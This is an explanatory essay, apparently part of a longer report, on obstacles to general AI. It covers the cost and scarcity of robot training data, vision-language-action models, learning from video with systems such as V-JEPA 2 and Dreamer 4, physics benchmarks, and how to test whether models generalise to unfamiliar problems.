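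## The shortage of examples for robots

Physical work presents almost the opposite problem to psychotherapy. Anyone can see whether a shirt is properly folded, but there is no internet-sized record of how to fold one. A film of someone folding a shirt is a less complete record than a written sentence, which contains every word its author chose. The film doesn't show how hard the person gripped the shirt, and a robot needs a command for every joint many times a second. Developers therefore have to make most of their training data themselves.

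### How developers record movements

The most direct way to collect examples is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. The recordings suit the robot well because they come from the robot itself. But Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* notes that making each recording occupies a robot and a person, who often can't feel what the robot is touching. Chen's *Take Ten-Thousand*, a report on China's robot data industry, adds that operators often suffered fatigue and joint pain.

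Developers can instead collect examples without a robot. Workers do the task using a pair of hand-held grippers shaped like a robot's, or using their own hands while wearing cameras and motion sensors. According to *AoE* (2026), equipment for one teleoperator costs over $50,000, compared with $300 to $800 for hand-held grippers and over $2,000 for wearable sensors. Developers then have to convert the movements to suit a machine with different joints and motors, so a few robot recordings still help. Help Net Security's *X Square Robot open sources its robot-free data collection framework* (2026) reports that a mix of about ten human recordings to each robot recording worked as well as robot recordings alone on the tasks the company measured.

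Developers can also have robots practise by trial and error, either in simulation or in the real world.

### What an hour costs

An hour of robot data takes much more than an hour to make. insidecm's *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (July 2026) uses figures from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot to estimate the cost. A busy station at AgiBot's site recorded about 200 clips a day of roughly 11 seconds each, or about 36 minutes of data. The average robot there seems to have produced less than 7 minutes a day. If a robot costs 308,100 yuan and lasts three years, and its operator earns 21 to 26 yuan an hour, a usable hour of data costs 740 to 890 yuan (about $110 to $130) at the busy station's rate and 3,990 to 4,800 yuan ($590 to $710) at the site's average. Buyers pay 500 to 1,000 yuan for an hour of data.

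Other sites may produce data much more cheaply. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) describes a centre in Wuhan where 70 trainers working eight-hour shifts with 46 robots produce about 100 usable hours a day. At the same wages and robot price, each usable hour would cost roughly 250 to 275 yuan. The two sites may define "usable" differently, but a difference this large suggests that the cost depends mostly on how well a site keeps its robots busy.

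Neither figure includes the cost of preparing the data for training, which can exceed the cost of collecting it, at least for recordings of people. An unnamed expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) puts preparation at 500 to 700 yuan an hour, compared with about 100 yuan to capture the footage.

### The largest datasets

The largest open dataset of robots doing tasks holds only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*. Zhang (2026) reports in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* that a training base in Beijing with over 150 robots has delivered nearly 30,000 hours. Recordings of people are far more plentiful. In *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, O'Shei (2026) describes a million-hour collection, a tenth of which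 is public. City News Service's *Shanghai's Maniformer Surpasses 1 Million Hours of Physical AI Data* covers another collection of similar size.

A person who is awake for 16 hours a day has 5,840 waking hours a year, which gives these equivalents:

| Dataset | Hours | Years of waking life |
|---|---|---|
| Largest open robot dataset | 3,500 | 0.6 |
| Beijing training base (robots) | 30,000 | 5 |
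| NVIDIA's public recordings of people | 100,000 | 17 |
| Maniformer's recordings of people | 1,000,000 | 171 |

Robot datasets are small even by human standards, though NVIDIA's public recordings alone cover about as many hours as a sixteen-year-old has been awake. No robot trained on such data can match a sixteen-year-old in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the shortage is partly a result of inefficient learning. The comparison slightly favours the teenager, who could also feel objects and try things to see what happened.

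### From images to movements

Most of the leading robot models are vision-language-action models. Developers start with a model that already handles images and text, and train it further on robot recordings so that it can produce movements too. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes how one works:

1. The model receives the current camera images and an instruction such as "clean the bedroom".
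2. It writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow".
3. A smaller network, called the action expert, turns that step and the images into 50 sets of joint commands, enough for one second of movement.
4. The robot carries them out, and the process repeats with new images.

The action expert uses a method called flow matching. During training, a program mixes random noise into recorded movements, and the network learns which way to shift the numbers to recover the recording. When the robot is working, the network starts with pure noise and shifts it in several small steps to produce a plausible movement. In the company's newer π0.7, the language model has 4 billion weights and the action expert has 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

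Since most of this training is imitation, small errors can still build up over a long task.

### How success grows with more data

Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on data from varying numbers of places. It tested the robot in homes it had never seen, on jobs such as putting away dishes and making beds. Performance rose steadily with the number of places. With about 100 places, it was close to that of a model that had also trained on data from the test homes.

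The company used only about 400 hours of recordings from the type of mobile robot it tested, but it added a lot of other data. It retrained the model without each source in turn to find out what that source contributed. The table gives the share of steps the robot completed.

| Training data | Cleaning tasks | Moving unfamiliar objects into a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without images and text from the web | 82% | 74% |
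| Without an older collection from various robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed robots recorded in many other homes | 57% | 31% |

Web data helped the robot recognise new kinds of object, and data from other robots helped with everything. A developer can therefore get much of the data a new robot needs from the web and other robots. But the experiment tested familiar skills in new places, so it provides little evidence about how much data a new skill requires.

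The robotics company Generalist has published the largest experiments on scale. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported in November 2025 that a model's error in predicting the next movement fell predictably as pre-training data increased, and concluded that robotics was "no longer limited by data". The company had 270,000 hours of data at the time and over 500,000 five months later, so it evidently still thought more data was worth collecting.

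Generalist's *GEN-1* describes the model trained on the larger dataset, which was collected from people wearing recording devices, without robots. With about an hour of robot data for each task, the model succeeded 99% of the time at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. GEN-0 averaged 64% on these tasks, and 19% without pre-training. The gap between 19% and 64% is the clearest evidence that pre-training on human movement helps. GEN-1 also had better algorithms and reinforcement learning, so more data explains only part of the rise from 64% to 99%.

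The number of demonstrations needed for a new task has since fallen further. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, tested ten short tasks, including opening jars and zips. The model succeeded 59% of the time with one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in its input and no change to its weights. Ten small updates to the weights, using five minutes of data (about 50 demonstrations), raised this to 83%. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports that NVIDIA's GR00T 2 averaged 71% across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each and 95% after five. Without any demonstrations, it completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. The companies used different tasks, so these scores can't show which model is better.

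If these results hold up outside the laboratory, a developer could pay once for expensive pre-training on human movement, then teach a robot each new skill with minutes of data instead of months. The robot could even learn a procedure that workers have carried out only six times, provided it was short and simple.

### Simulation and practice

For walking, simulation has largely replaced demonstrations. The robot maker Figure had a digital copy of its humanoid attempt to walk millions of times, and Understanding AI reports that the resulting model also worked on the physical robot. Another company, Skild, trained a model on the equivalent of 1,000 years of simulated practice. It could control a four-legged robot even after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half. Developers usually use a technique called domain randomisation, varying friction, terrain and other conditions at random during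 training so that real conditions are likely to fall within the range the model has practised.

Handling objects is harder for two reasons. The first is that random attempts rarely succeed. In a 2017 experiment on hammering a nail in simulation, reinforcement learning failed when the only reward was for completing the task. It succeeded after 50 hours with extra rewards for steps along the way, and after about six hours when the researchers supplied 25 human demonstrations instead.

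The second reason is that simulators model contact poorly. Goldberg (2025) notes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. The Allen Institute for AI tried to compensate with variety, generating 5,704 hours of simulated demonstrations in 94,200 different environments. The resulting model could put an apple on a plate with a real robot, but the researchers did not attempt tasks involving cloth, rope or fitting one part into another.

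Simulators have since begun to cover some of these cases. NVIDIA's latest software models cables and cloth, and Docca describes a company, MicroAGI, using it to train a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables. GEN-1.5 can copy a demonstration recorded entirely in simulation, though its pre-training included no simulated data.

Real robots can practise too, which avoids the errors of simulation but takes time and wears out hardware. Physical Intelligence has a method that makes robots faster at precise tasks with a few hours of practice. The company then trained π0.7 on data from its specialised models' reinforcement learning. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that this single model matched the specialised ones at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. So far, practice on real robots has mostly improved skills the robots already had, much as reinforcement learning usually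 does with language models.

### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, argued in August 2025 that the shortage of examples would delay general-purpose robots for much longer than investors expect. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, whereas the largest robot dataset then reported held about one year of data. Goldberg thought neither simulation nor internet video was precise enough to fill the gap.

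Goldberg proposes putting robots to work sooner by combining learned models with conventional engineering. Separate programs calculate the joint angles, plan a path and clean up sensor readings, and engineers can test or replace each one independently. The robots then collect data while doing useful work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted over 100 million packages.

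The gap has narrowed since then, but how far depends on what counts as robot data. If the 100,000 years are round the clock, they come to about 880 million hours. That is about 29,000 times the Beijing base's 30,000 hours, and about 900 times a million hours of recordings of people. Yang (2026) reports in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that the data company Micro1 receives over 160,000 hours of video a month. At that rate, Micro1 alone would need about 450 years to reach 880 million hours.

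There is no good reason to think that robots need as many hours of examples as it would take to read a language model's training text. Robot models can start with what a vision-language model has already learned from that text, as π0.5 does. People who sell data disagree widely about how many hours robots need. The founder of Mifeng, a Chinese data platform, estimates about 100 million, while a Micro1 executive thinks it is probably billions.

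Others expect fleets of working robots to supply the data. The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work* puts worldwide shipments of humanoid robots at about 19,100 in the first half of 2026. If all of them worked 20 hours a day and saved everything, they would record 880 million hours in a little over six years. But people would keep them running only if they were useful, and the robots need data to become useful. Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Fleet data is also repetitive. Ambi's 22 years of data average about seven seconds a package and contain very little that would help a robot cook.

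Goldberg accepts that models trained on enough data will eventually outperform conventional engineering, so the dispute is mainly about timing. The results of 2026 favour those who expect this to happen soon. GEN-1 reached 99% on some tasks without a large robot dataset, and robots can now learn much more from a few demonstrations than they could in 2025. Goldberg's advice still makes sense for a company that needs a dependable machine this year.

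### What robots can do unaided

As of December 2026, robots can repeat some practised tasks for hours. GEN-1 folded 200 boxes in a row without help, and packed blocks 1,800 times. Even a 99% success rate may be too low for some factories, because a robot that folds a box every 12 seconds would fail about three times an hour. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot worked on its own 92% of the time in commercial trials.

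Robots are still much less reliable at unfamiliar tasks. When Physical Intelligence asked π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task it had no demonstrations of, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when someone talked it through each step. It was more impressive at folding laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, even though its training included no examples of those arms folding laundry. Its success rate matched that of expert human operators who had an average of 375 hours' experience of teleoperation but were using those arms for this task for the first time.

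Robots still can't do complex, open-ended jobs on their own. Dwarkesh Patel points out that millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough to teach them, while a person can learn to operate almost any robot remotely within hours. If the same robot does better with a person at the controls, clumsy hardware can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether AGI requires robots that work

Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their proposed definition of AGI, so a system could meet it without overcoming this obstacle. The same is true of the median-human standard that Genewein and colleagues use, which covers only cognitive tasks.

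Goldfeder and colleagues want systems that can adapt to outperform people at any human task, which includes physical work. A shortage of robot data is a serious obstacle to this goal unless robots can learn from much less data.

Chollet's definition of intelligence depends on the chosen range of tasks. If that range includes physical tasks, learning to open a jar from one demonstration must be judged against the system's prior knowledge. GEN-1.5 had been in pre-training for over eight months before the jar demonstration.

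## What models can learn from video

Ordinary video could relieve the shortage of robot data, because there is so much more of it. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, learned from over a million hours of internet video, nearly 300 times as much as the largest open dataset of robots doing tasks. Bouchard argues in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* that models can't learn from video as they do from text. But the evidence that models can learn from video varies by skill. It is strong for recognising what a video shows, mixed for predicting what happens next and for acting, and thin for reasoning in general.

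### Why video is harder than text

Bouchard is right that the number of possible next frames is enormous. A small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels can take 256^196,608 forms, a number with more than 470,000 digits, while a language model typically chooses each token from about 100,000. But twenty tokens of text can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms, and language models make this manageable by generating one token at a time, just as a video model can build up a frame in stages.

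A bigger problem is that single pixels mean nothing on their own. To predict every pixel of a street scene one second ahead, a model has to predict the position of every leaf. If each pixel counts equally, the leaves may affect the model's score more than whether a car stops at a red light.

The future is also uncertain. If a ball might roll left or right, a network that minimises its average squared error in pixels will predict a faint ball in both places, even though the real ball will go only one way.

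A recording also leaves out causes, such as the force of a person's grip. Footage of a video game shows a character jumping but not which key the player pressed. A viewer also cannot find out what would have happened if the person had done something else.

### Generating future frames

The most direct approach is to generate the next frames anyway. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe how Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system that learned to play Minecraft, does this:

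1. One network compresses each frame into a few hundred short lists of numbers, from which it can rebuild the picture.
2. A second network learns to recover clean compressed frames from noisy ones, given the earlier frames and any recorded actions. This is a version of flow matching, the method that π0.5 uses to produce movements.
3. To generate a frame, the second network starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes. The result becomes part of the input for the next frame.

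Different noise produces different frames, so the model can show the ball going left one time and right another without listing the possible frames or averaging them. This largely answers Bouchard's objection that video prediction has no natural form, though the model may still use much of its capacity on details such as leaves.

### Predicting a representation

V-JEPA 2 avoids predicting pixels at all. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it to predict a learned representation of a video, meaning lists of numbers that describe its contents:

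1. A program cuts a clip into small patches and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into a representation.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, receives this representation and the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the representations of those patches.
4. A second copy of the encoder, the target encoder, processes the whole clip and supplies the correct answers.

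The training program minimises

‖P(E(x), m) − T(y)‖₁

where x is the clip with patches hidden, y is the whole clip, m gives the hidden positions, and E, P and T are the encoder, predictor and target encoder. The vertical bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The encoder can leave out the exact position of each leaf if nothing in the visible patches would help to predict it.

The danger is that both encoders could give every clip the same representation. The predictor would then always be right, and the model would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, the training program adjusts only E and P to reduce the error. T's weights are a running average of E's, so after each step they become

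a × (T's weights) + (1 − a) × (E's weights)

with a slightly below 1. The program therefore can't reduce the error by making the answers easier, and the answers change slowly enough for E to learn something useful from them. This makes collapse less likely, but a constant representation would still give an error of zero. *OmniRAS* (2026), which applies the method to films of surgery, points out that a falling error therefore doesn't show that the representation is improving. Researchers have to test it on other tasks.

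The next version, V-JEPA 2.1, also predicts representations of the visible patches. *Human-JEPA* (2026) attributes the model's better representation of fine detail to this change.

### Recovering the missing actions

Some researchers try to infer the actions that caused what a video shows. For VPT, a Minecraft system from 2022, OpenAI paid contractors to play while a program recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements. One model learned from these recordings to infer the player's actions from the video. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one, because the model is also given the frames that follow it. This model then labelled 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from YouTube with the players' likely actions, and a second model learned to imitate the players.

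Google DeepMind's Genie learns from video without recorded actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that one part of the system infers a "latent action" from the change between frames, and another predicts the next frame from the current one and that action. The latent action is a short code with too little room to describe the whole next frame, so it can only capture something simpler, such as "move left". But the code may also pick up changes that nobody controlled, such as a shaking camera. To use the system to control a real machine, someone still has to find out which command corresponds to each code.

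A model may need only a few labels to learn what actions do. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on 2,541 hours of gameplay video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 of them. On two measures of image accuracy, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from having all the actions. In another test, the model had actions from the game's ordinary world but only unlabelled video of two others that look very different. It achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement in those worlds. However, the controls were the same in all three worlds, whereas a person's hand and a robot's gripper are controlled differently.

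### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, a co-author of the V-JEPA 2 paper, thinks that world models which predict representations are a better route to adaptable machines than language models. He argues that the physical world is too detailed and random for pixel prediction to be a sensible goal, so a model should predict only a compact description of what matters. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues summarise this point as "Pixels are not state." If the model can also predict the effects of actions, a machine can compare plans before trying any, and so attempt a task for which it has no examples.

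The argument against language models is that their errors build up, as they can when a model imitates an expert. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, all n tokens are right with probability (1 − e)^n. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, whereas a language model can correct its mistakes. Errors also build up in world models that predict one step at a time, and Assran and colleagues list this among the reasons their own system can't plan far ahead.

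The first part of the argument is stronger, but it doesn't clearly favour V-JEPA over models that generate pictures. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Dreamer 4 as an example of the right approach because it predicts compressed frames rather than raw pixels, even though it learned to compress frames by reconstructing their pixels.

### Recognising what a video shows

To test what V-JEPA 2 had learned, Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and used labelled examples to train a small classifier on its representations. On Something-Something v2, a test of recognising everyday hand movements, V-JEPA 2 scored 75.3%, while the best model they tested that was trained on still images scored 55.4%. V-JEPA 2 was slightly worse than the best image models at naming objects in photographs, so it mainly gained an understanding of motion from video.

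Increasing the number of training videos from 2 million to 22 million raised the average score on six tests by only one percentage point. Combined with a larger model, longer training and longer, higher-resolution clips, the extra data raised the average by four points, to 88.2%.

These scores refute the broad version of Bouchard's claim. People supplied the labels, but the model learned the representation that made them useful without any labels. Bouchard has also accepted that V-JEPA 2 may be progress, but distrusts Meta's account of its own results.

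### Predicting what happens next

Predicting is harder, and the results depend heavily on the situation. When V-JEPA 2 predicted what a cook would do one second later, the correct action was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the previous best model. Its accuracy fell for predictions further ahead.

Habits are enough for many such guesses, so tests of physics are more revealing. In 2024 Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated balls that obeyed simple laws of motion. With larger models and more data, predictions became almost perfect within the range of conditions used in training but improved little outside it. The models seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a law, and they matched examples by colour before size or speed.

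*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell possible events from impossible ones. In one scene a ball rolls down a path, and in the impossible version it passes through a brick. Models that predict video passed if their prediction error was higher for the impossible version. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%, compared with 50% for guessing and 96.4% for people. An earlier V-JEPA had scored 98.3% on an older test, but its scenes were much simpler.

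The way these tests measure surprise may partly explain the low scores. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that they usually add up a model's errors over large parts of the video, so it is hard to tell whether the impossible event caused them. Later researchers avoided this problem by training classifiers on the models' internal representations, but still got low scores. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports about 58% for a version of V-JEPA 2, and *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports between 55% and 68% for a range of video models. Measuring a model's errors works better in simple settings. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a small world model whose errors rose consistently when objects jumped to a new place.

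Physics-IQ compares generated videos with films of real experiments. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers filmed 66 experiments, including some with liquids and falling dominoes, twice each from three angles. A model receives the opening of a film, or a single frame from it, and generates the next five seconds. The score measures how well the movement matches the real film in place, time and amount, relative to how well the two real films match each other. The original study, *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), concluded that models might be able to learn some physics from video alone, but still had much to learn.

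Some of the original scores measured things the test was not meant to measure. Rädsch and colleagues found unclear instructions for 69 of the 198 test videos. When one model had to show a rubber duck sitting still on a table, it added a hand that reached in and touched the duck. Fifty-nine videos, including some of those 69, contained movements unrelated to the experiment. After the researchers corrected these faults and changed the scoring, the top model of six fell to third and the fourth-placed model fell to last. A generated video can also lose marks for showing a different but equally possible outcome.

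Instructions can also make a model look better than it is. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) asks whether a generated apple falls because the model represents gravity or because the instruction mentioned falling.

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using pairs of almost identical pictures. In one picture, a box rests far enough onto a table to stay there. In the other, it is a few millimetres further out and will fall. The instructions describe the possible outcomes without identifying the correct one, and a model must get both pictures right to solve the pair. Guessing would solve 25% of pairs. The best of 11 models, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of realistic pairs but only 5.3% of simulated ones, an average of 18.3%.

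A model can score below chance just by always showing the box falling, which solves no pairs, or by producing unclear videos, which count as wrong. A further test on simulated scenes is more informative. It moved the box in equal steps, only one of which took it past the tipping point. A model that is given pictures and answers in words changed its prediction on 61% of the steps that crossed the tipping point and 15% of the other steps. The video models changed theirs about equally often on both kinds of step.

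The pictures therefore contained enough information, but the video models didn't use it. When Luo and colleagues told Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 what would happen, it solved 73.7% of pairs, so difficulty in drawing the outcome explains only part of the failure.

Bouchard is therefore partly right about prediction. Models can learn from video how things usually move, and can learn very accurate rules in a narrow setting. They are still poor at predicting which of two familiar outcomes a scene will lead to. Larger video models did little better on the Flip Test, so more training of the same kind may not be enough.

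### Learning to act

V-JEPA 2 gives the best evidence here that ordinary video can help a robot. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including its movements. The predictor learned how each movement would change the representation of the scene. To carry out a task, the system works like this:

1. It receives a picture of the goal and converts it into a representation.
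2. It tries 800 possible movements in the predictor and finds those whose predicted results are closest to the goal.
3. It repeats this ten times, each time trying movements similar to the best so far.
4. The robot makes the chosen movement, and the process starts again with a new camera image.

The researchers compared the system with Octo, a robot model that learned by imitation from over a million recorded robot movements. They tested both models on robot arms in two laboratories where neither had trained, with 20 attempts at each task.

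| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

This suggests that video can replace a lot of robot data, but the two systems also choose their movements differently. A version of V-JEPA 2 without the video training would have been a better comparison. Training on a lot of video also doesn't guarantee success. NVIDIA's Cosmos, which generates frames, had trained on 20 million hours but never picked up and placed either object. It was also so slow that, even with four minutes for each decision, it could try only a tenth as many movements in each round as V-JEPA 2.

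V-JEPA 2 was also slow, taking 16 seconds to choose each movement and nearly five minutes to choose the 18 needed to pick up and place a cup. For these tasks it also needed pictures of the intermediate steps, and the researchers had to find a suitable camera position by trial and error. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a successor that keeps V-JEPA's encoder but replaces the 62 hours of robot data with a large mixture of robot demonstrations, which suggests that its developers thought more robot data would still be useful.

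Much of the video used to train V-JEPA 2 shows people, including a large collection of online tutorials, so its results are evidence that learning can transfer from people to robots. But the model learned a way of representing scenes from this video, and the robot didn't learn a particular skill, such as tying a knot, by watching someone do it. Generalist's robots benefited from hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings of people, but those people wore devices that recorded their movements, and ordinary films don't include that data.

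Dreamer 4 was trained to play Minecraft without practising in the real game. Hafner and colleagues first trained its world model on the contractors' 2,541 hours of recorded play. They then trained the system to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete tasks such as making a tool. Finally, the system practised using RL entirely inside the world model.

The challenge was to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 found one in 0.7% of 1,000 games lasting an hour each, and made an iron pickaxe, the last tool it needed, in 29%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3, which had learned from images and text, made the pickaxe in 11%. An earlier Dreamer had already found diamonds, but it learned to do so by playing the actual game for up to 100 million steps, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World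 Models* (2023).

This is an impressive result for a system that learned without playing the game, but it doesn't show that video alone is enough, because the recordings included every keystroke and labels for important events. Those records seem to have been very valuable. In the same study, a simple imitation model trained only on the contractors' recordings did better than VPT, which had learned from about a hundred times as much YouTube gameplay with inferred actions. The newer model's better design probably explains some of the difference.

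Bouchard is right that video alone doesn't yet teach machines to act. If the claim is that video can't help, though, it is wrong, because a small amount of action data can make a much larger amount of video useful, at least for simple tasks or within one game.

### Whether video teaches general reasoning

Language models learned to translate, write code and answer questions mostly by predicting text. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that video models are starting to develop a similar range of abilities. They gave Veo 3, a Google video generator, a picture and a written instruction for each of 62 kinds of task, and judged 12 generated videos for each. Veo 3 could often outline objects, show which things would float, or move a circle through a maze. Given ten attempts at each small maze, it solved 78%, compared with 14% for Veo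 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier.

The improvement is large, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from general reasoning. A language model rewrites each instruction before Veo receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that another language model couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone. Even so, the wording of the instruction changed Veo 3's success rate at completing symmetrical patterns by up to 64 percentage points. Google hasn't published Veo's training data, so outsiders can't check whether it included animations of similar puzzles.

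No experiment has shown that training on video makes a model better at planning a budget or finding a flaw in an argument. Models learn these skills from text partly because people write down their reasons. A silent film of a mechanic repairing a pump shows which part she replaced but not why she ruled out the others. If she explains her reasoning aloud, a developer can transcribe her words and train a language model on them.

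Bouchard's claim is therefore most convincing for general reasoning, but that is where it matters least for AGI, because models can learn to reason from text. Video matters more for understanding physical situations, but even there, a model that answers in words was the best at telling which boxes would fall.

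## How to test generalisation to unfamiliar problems

Poor generalisation, the last obstacle on Bouchard's list, is easiest to measure when researchers have made all the training data themselves, as Kang and colleagues did for their video models. Outsiders don't know what a frontier language model has trained on, so a good score on a hard test may mean that the model can handle unfamiliar problems, or only that these problems were familiar to it.

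### Four kinds of unfamiliar problem

A test can differ from training in at least four ways.

1. The inputs are new but the task is the same. Bouchard gives an example in the comments on *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*. Image models recognised objects such as folding chairs 99.6% of the time in ordinary poses, but only 67.1% of the time in unusual ones, such as upside down. People did equally well with both.
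2. The parts are familiar but the combination is new. A model may have learned "jump" and "walk twice" without ever meeting "jump twice".
3. The rules are new. DeepMind's MuZero learned to play 57 Atari games, but it could not have played a 58th without more training.
4. The goal is new, and the learner has to work out what it should be trying to achieve, like a person who sits down at an unknown game with no instructions.

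A model can do well on one kind of generalisation and badly on another, so a claim that models "generalise" or "don't generalise" means little until someone specifies which kind.

### What theory guarantees

The best-known mathematical result is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It concerns a classifier h that answers yes or no:

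ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the classifier's error rate on the kind of data it was trained on, and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the test data. The second term, ½d, is the distance between the two domains. Any two classifiers that the learner could have ended up with disagree at some rate in each domain, and ½d is the largest difference between those two rates over all such pairs. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest total error across both domains that any single available classifier can achieve.

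To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest combined error on the training and test data. On the test data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on the test data than on the training data, and there they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding up these errors gives the bound.

If a classifier has a training error of 2%, ½d is 0.10 and λ is 1%, its test error is at most 13%. With the same training error and λ, a ½d of 0.97 or more raises the bound to at least 100%, so it no longer limits the test error. A low training error therefore guarantees a low test error only if the two domains are also close and some available classifier works in both.

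The bound sets a maximum on a model's error far from its training data. It doesn't prove that the model must fail there, though it is sometimes read that way. A program that correctly sorts lists of ten numbers may sort lists of a million just as well, however different the two kinds of list are. The bound is also weak for large networks, because they can represent so many classifiers that some pair will probably disagree much more in one domain than in the other. And it assumes that the classifier is fixed before the test, so it doesn't cover a system that explores and revises its answers during the test.

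### Experiments with known training data

Experiments on small models can be more informative, because the researchers know exactly what is new to the model. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Lake and Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks got almost every command right when tested on a random sample of all the commands. But when "jump" appeared in training only on its own, the best network correctly translated 1.2% of the longer commands containing "jump".

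In 2023 the same researchers largely solved this problem by training a network on a long series of small tasks in which the words kept changing their meanings. This can be accurately described either as teaching the network to combine words or as making new combinations a familiar kind of problem. The same ambiguity makes it hard to interpret the scores of frontier models.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that chain-of-thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer, imitates the form of reasoning and breaks down outside the training data. They trained small language models from scratch to apply two operations in a row to a string of letters, writing out the intermediate step. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moved the letters along the string. The models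 were perfect on the combinations they had practised. When they had practised every combination except the alphabet shift done twice, they got that one completely right 0.01% of the time, though a little extra training on a new combination was enough for them to learn it. They also failed on strings slightly shorter or longer than those in training.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke replied that the models were far too small to show what large ones do, and that shifting letters gives a model no chance to do the things that make reasoning useful, such as trying an approach and abandoning it. This is a strong objection to the general conclusion. The 2023 experiment also suggests that a model that has seen only three combinations of two operations is unlikely to learn how to combine operations in general. The study shows that writing out steps does not by itself make a model generalise, but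 it provides little evidence about a model that has seen millions of kinds of problem.

### How far reinforcement learning carries over

For larger models, researchers can train on one subject and test on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little in other subjects. The researchers then trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics alone. RL on the problems also improved the model in other subjects, while imitating worked solutions often made it worse at them, so generalisation depends on the training method as well as the data.

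Generalisation also depends on the subject. A 2025 study called Guru applied RL in six areas and tested whether training in one improved performance in the others. Models improved at mathematics, code and science, which are common in pre-training data, even when the RL was in a different area. They improved at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mainly when trained on them directly. This suggests that RL in one area mostly helps a model use what it learned about other areas in pre-training. It fits the finding by Zhang, Neubig and Yue that RL carried arithmetic over to a new setting only with some help from pre-training.

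These models are small by 2026 standards, and the developers of the largest models don't publish comparable experiments. The main alternative is to test models on new problems.

### How tests fail

A sound test uses unpublished problems whose rules differ from those of any public examples. Every model should get the same tools and no hints, and people who have never seen the problems should take the test under similar conditions.

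The simplest way a test of generalisation can fail is for its answers to leak into the models' training data. To check for this, researchers at Scale AI wrote over 1,000 new school mathematics problems in 2024 to match a popular public test. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, though the best ones did about equally well on both sets.

Keeping the test private prevents leaks, but a developer can still generate huge numbers of similar problems and train a model on them. The software around a model can also solve part of a problem, for instance by supplying a strategy that a person devised. Without a human baseline, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a weakness in the model or just a very hard test.

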